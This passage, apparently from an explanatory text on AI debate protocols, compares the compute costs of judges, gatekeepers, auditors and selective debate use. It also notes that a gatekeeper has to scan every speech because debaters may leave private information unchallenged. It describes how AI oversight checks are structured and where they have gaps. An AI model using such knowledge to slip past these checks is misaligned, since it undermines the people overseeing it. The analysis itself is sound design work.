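A decision takes one model call with a single judge who is given an instruction, and four with a separate gatekeeper and three objections. An auditor that reruns one debate in every 50, using 100 calls each time, adds an average of two calls per debate. Restarting the debaters may take more computing than any of this, because they have to rewrite some of their speeches. These steps all use computing, whereas a court or forensic laboratory has to pay a second person to learn each case.

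A developer can reduce the cost by using the full procedure selectively. *TRACE* recommends running a debate only when a warning sign, the stakes and the budget together justify it. Ji tested a program that predicted which items would benefit from discussion by the full panel, which takes six model calls per item. The program reduced the text that the models processed by 24% to 45% with no detectable loss of accuracy. However, the test used only 50 examples from each data set, so it could have missed a moderate loss.

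Writing and maintaining the rules also takes work. In *Trace2Policy*, people spent about 70 hours refining the rules for damage claims, while an automated version took two to three hours and cost $5 to $10. The automated rules were about as accurate as the hand-refined ones at deciding whether to approve a claim. Once someone has turned a rule into a program, applying it costs almost nothing, although a model may still have to extract the facts.

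Ruling only on objections also saves model calls, but it works only if one of the debaters has a reason to object. If an item of evidence contains a customer's private information and neither debater minds, neither will object. The gatekeeper therefore has to scan every speech to enforce policy-based exclusions.
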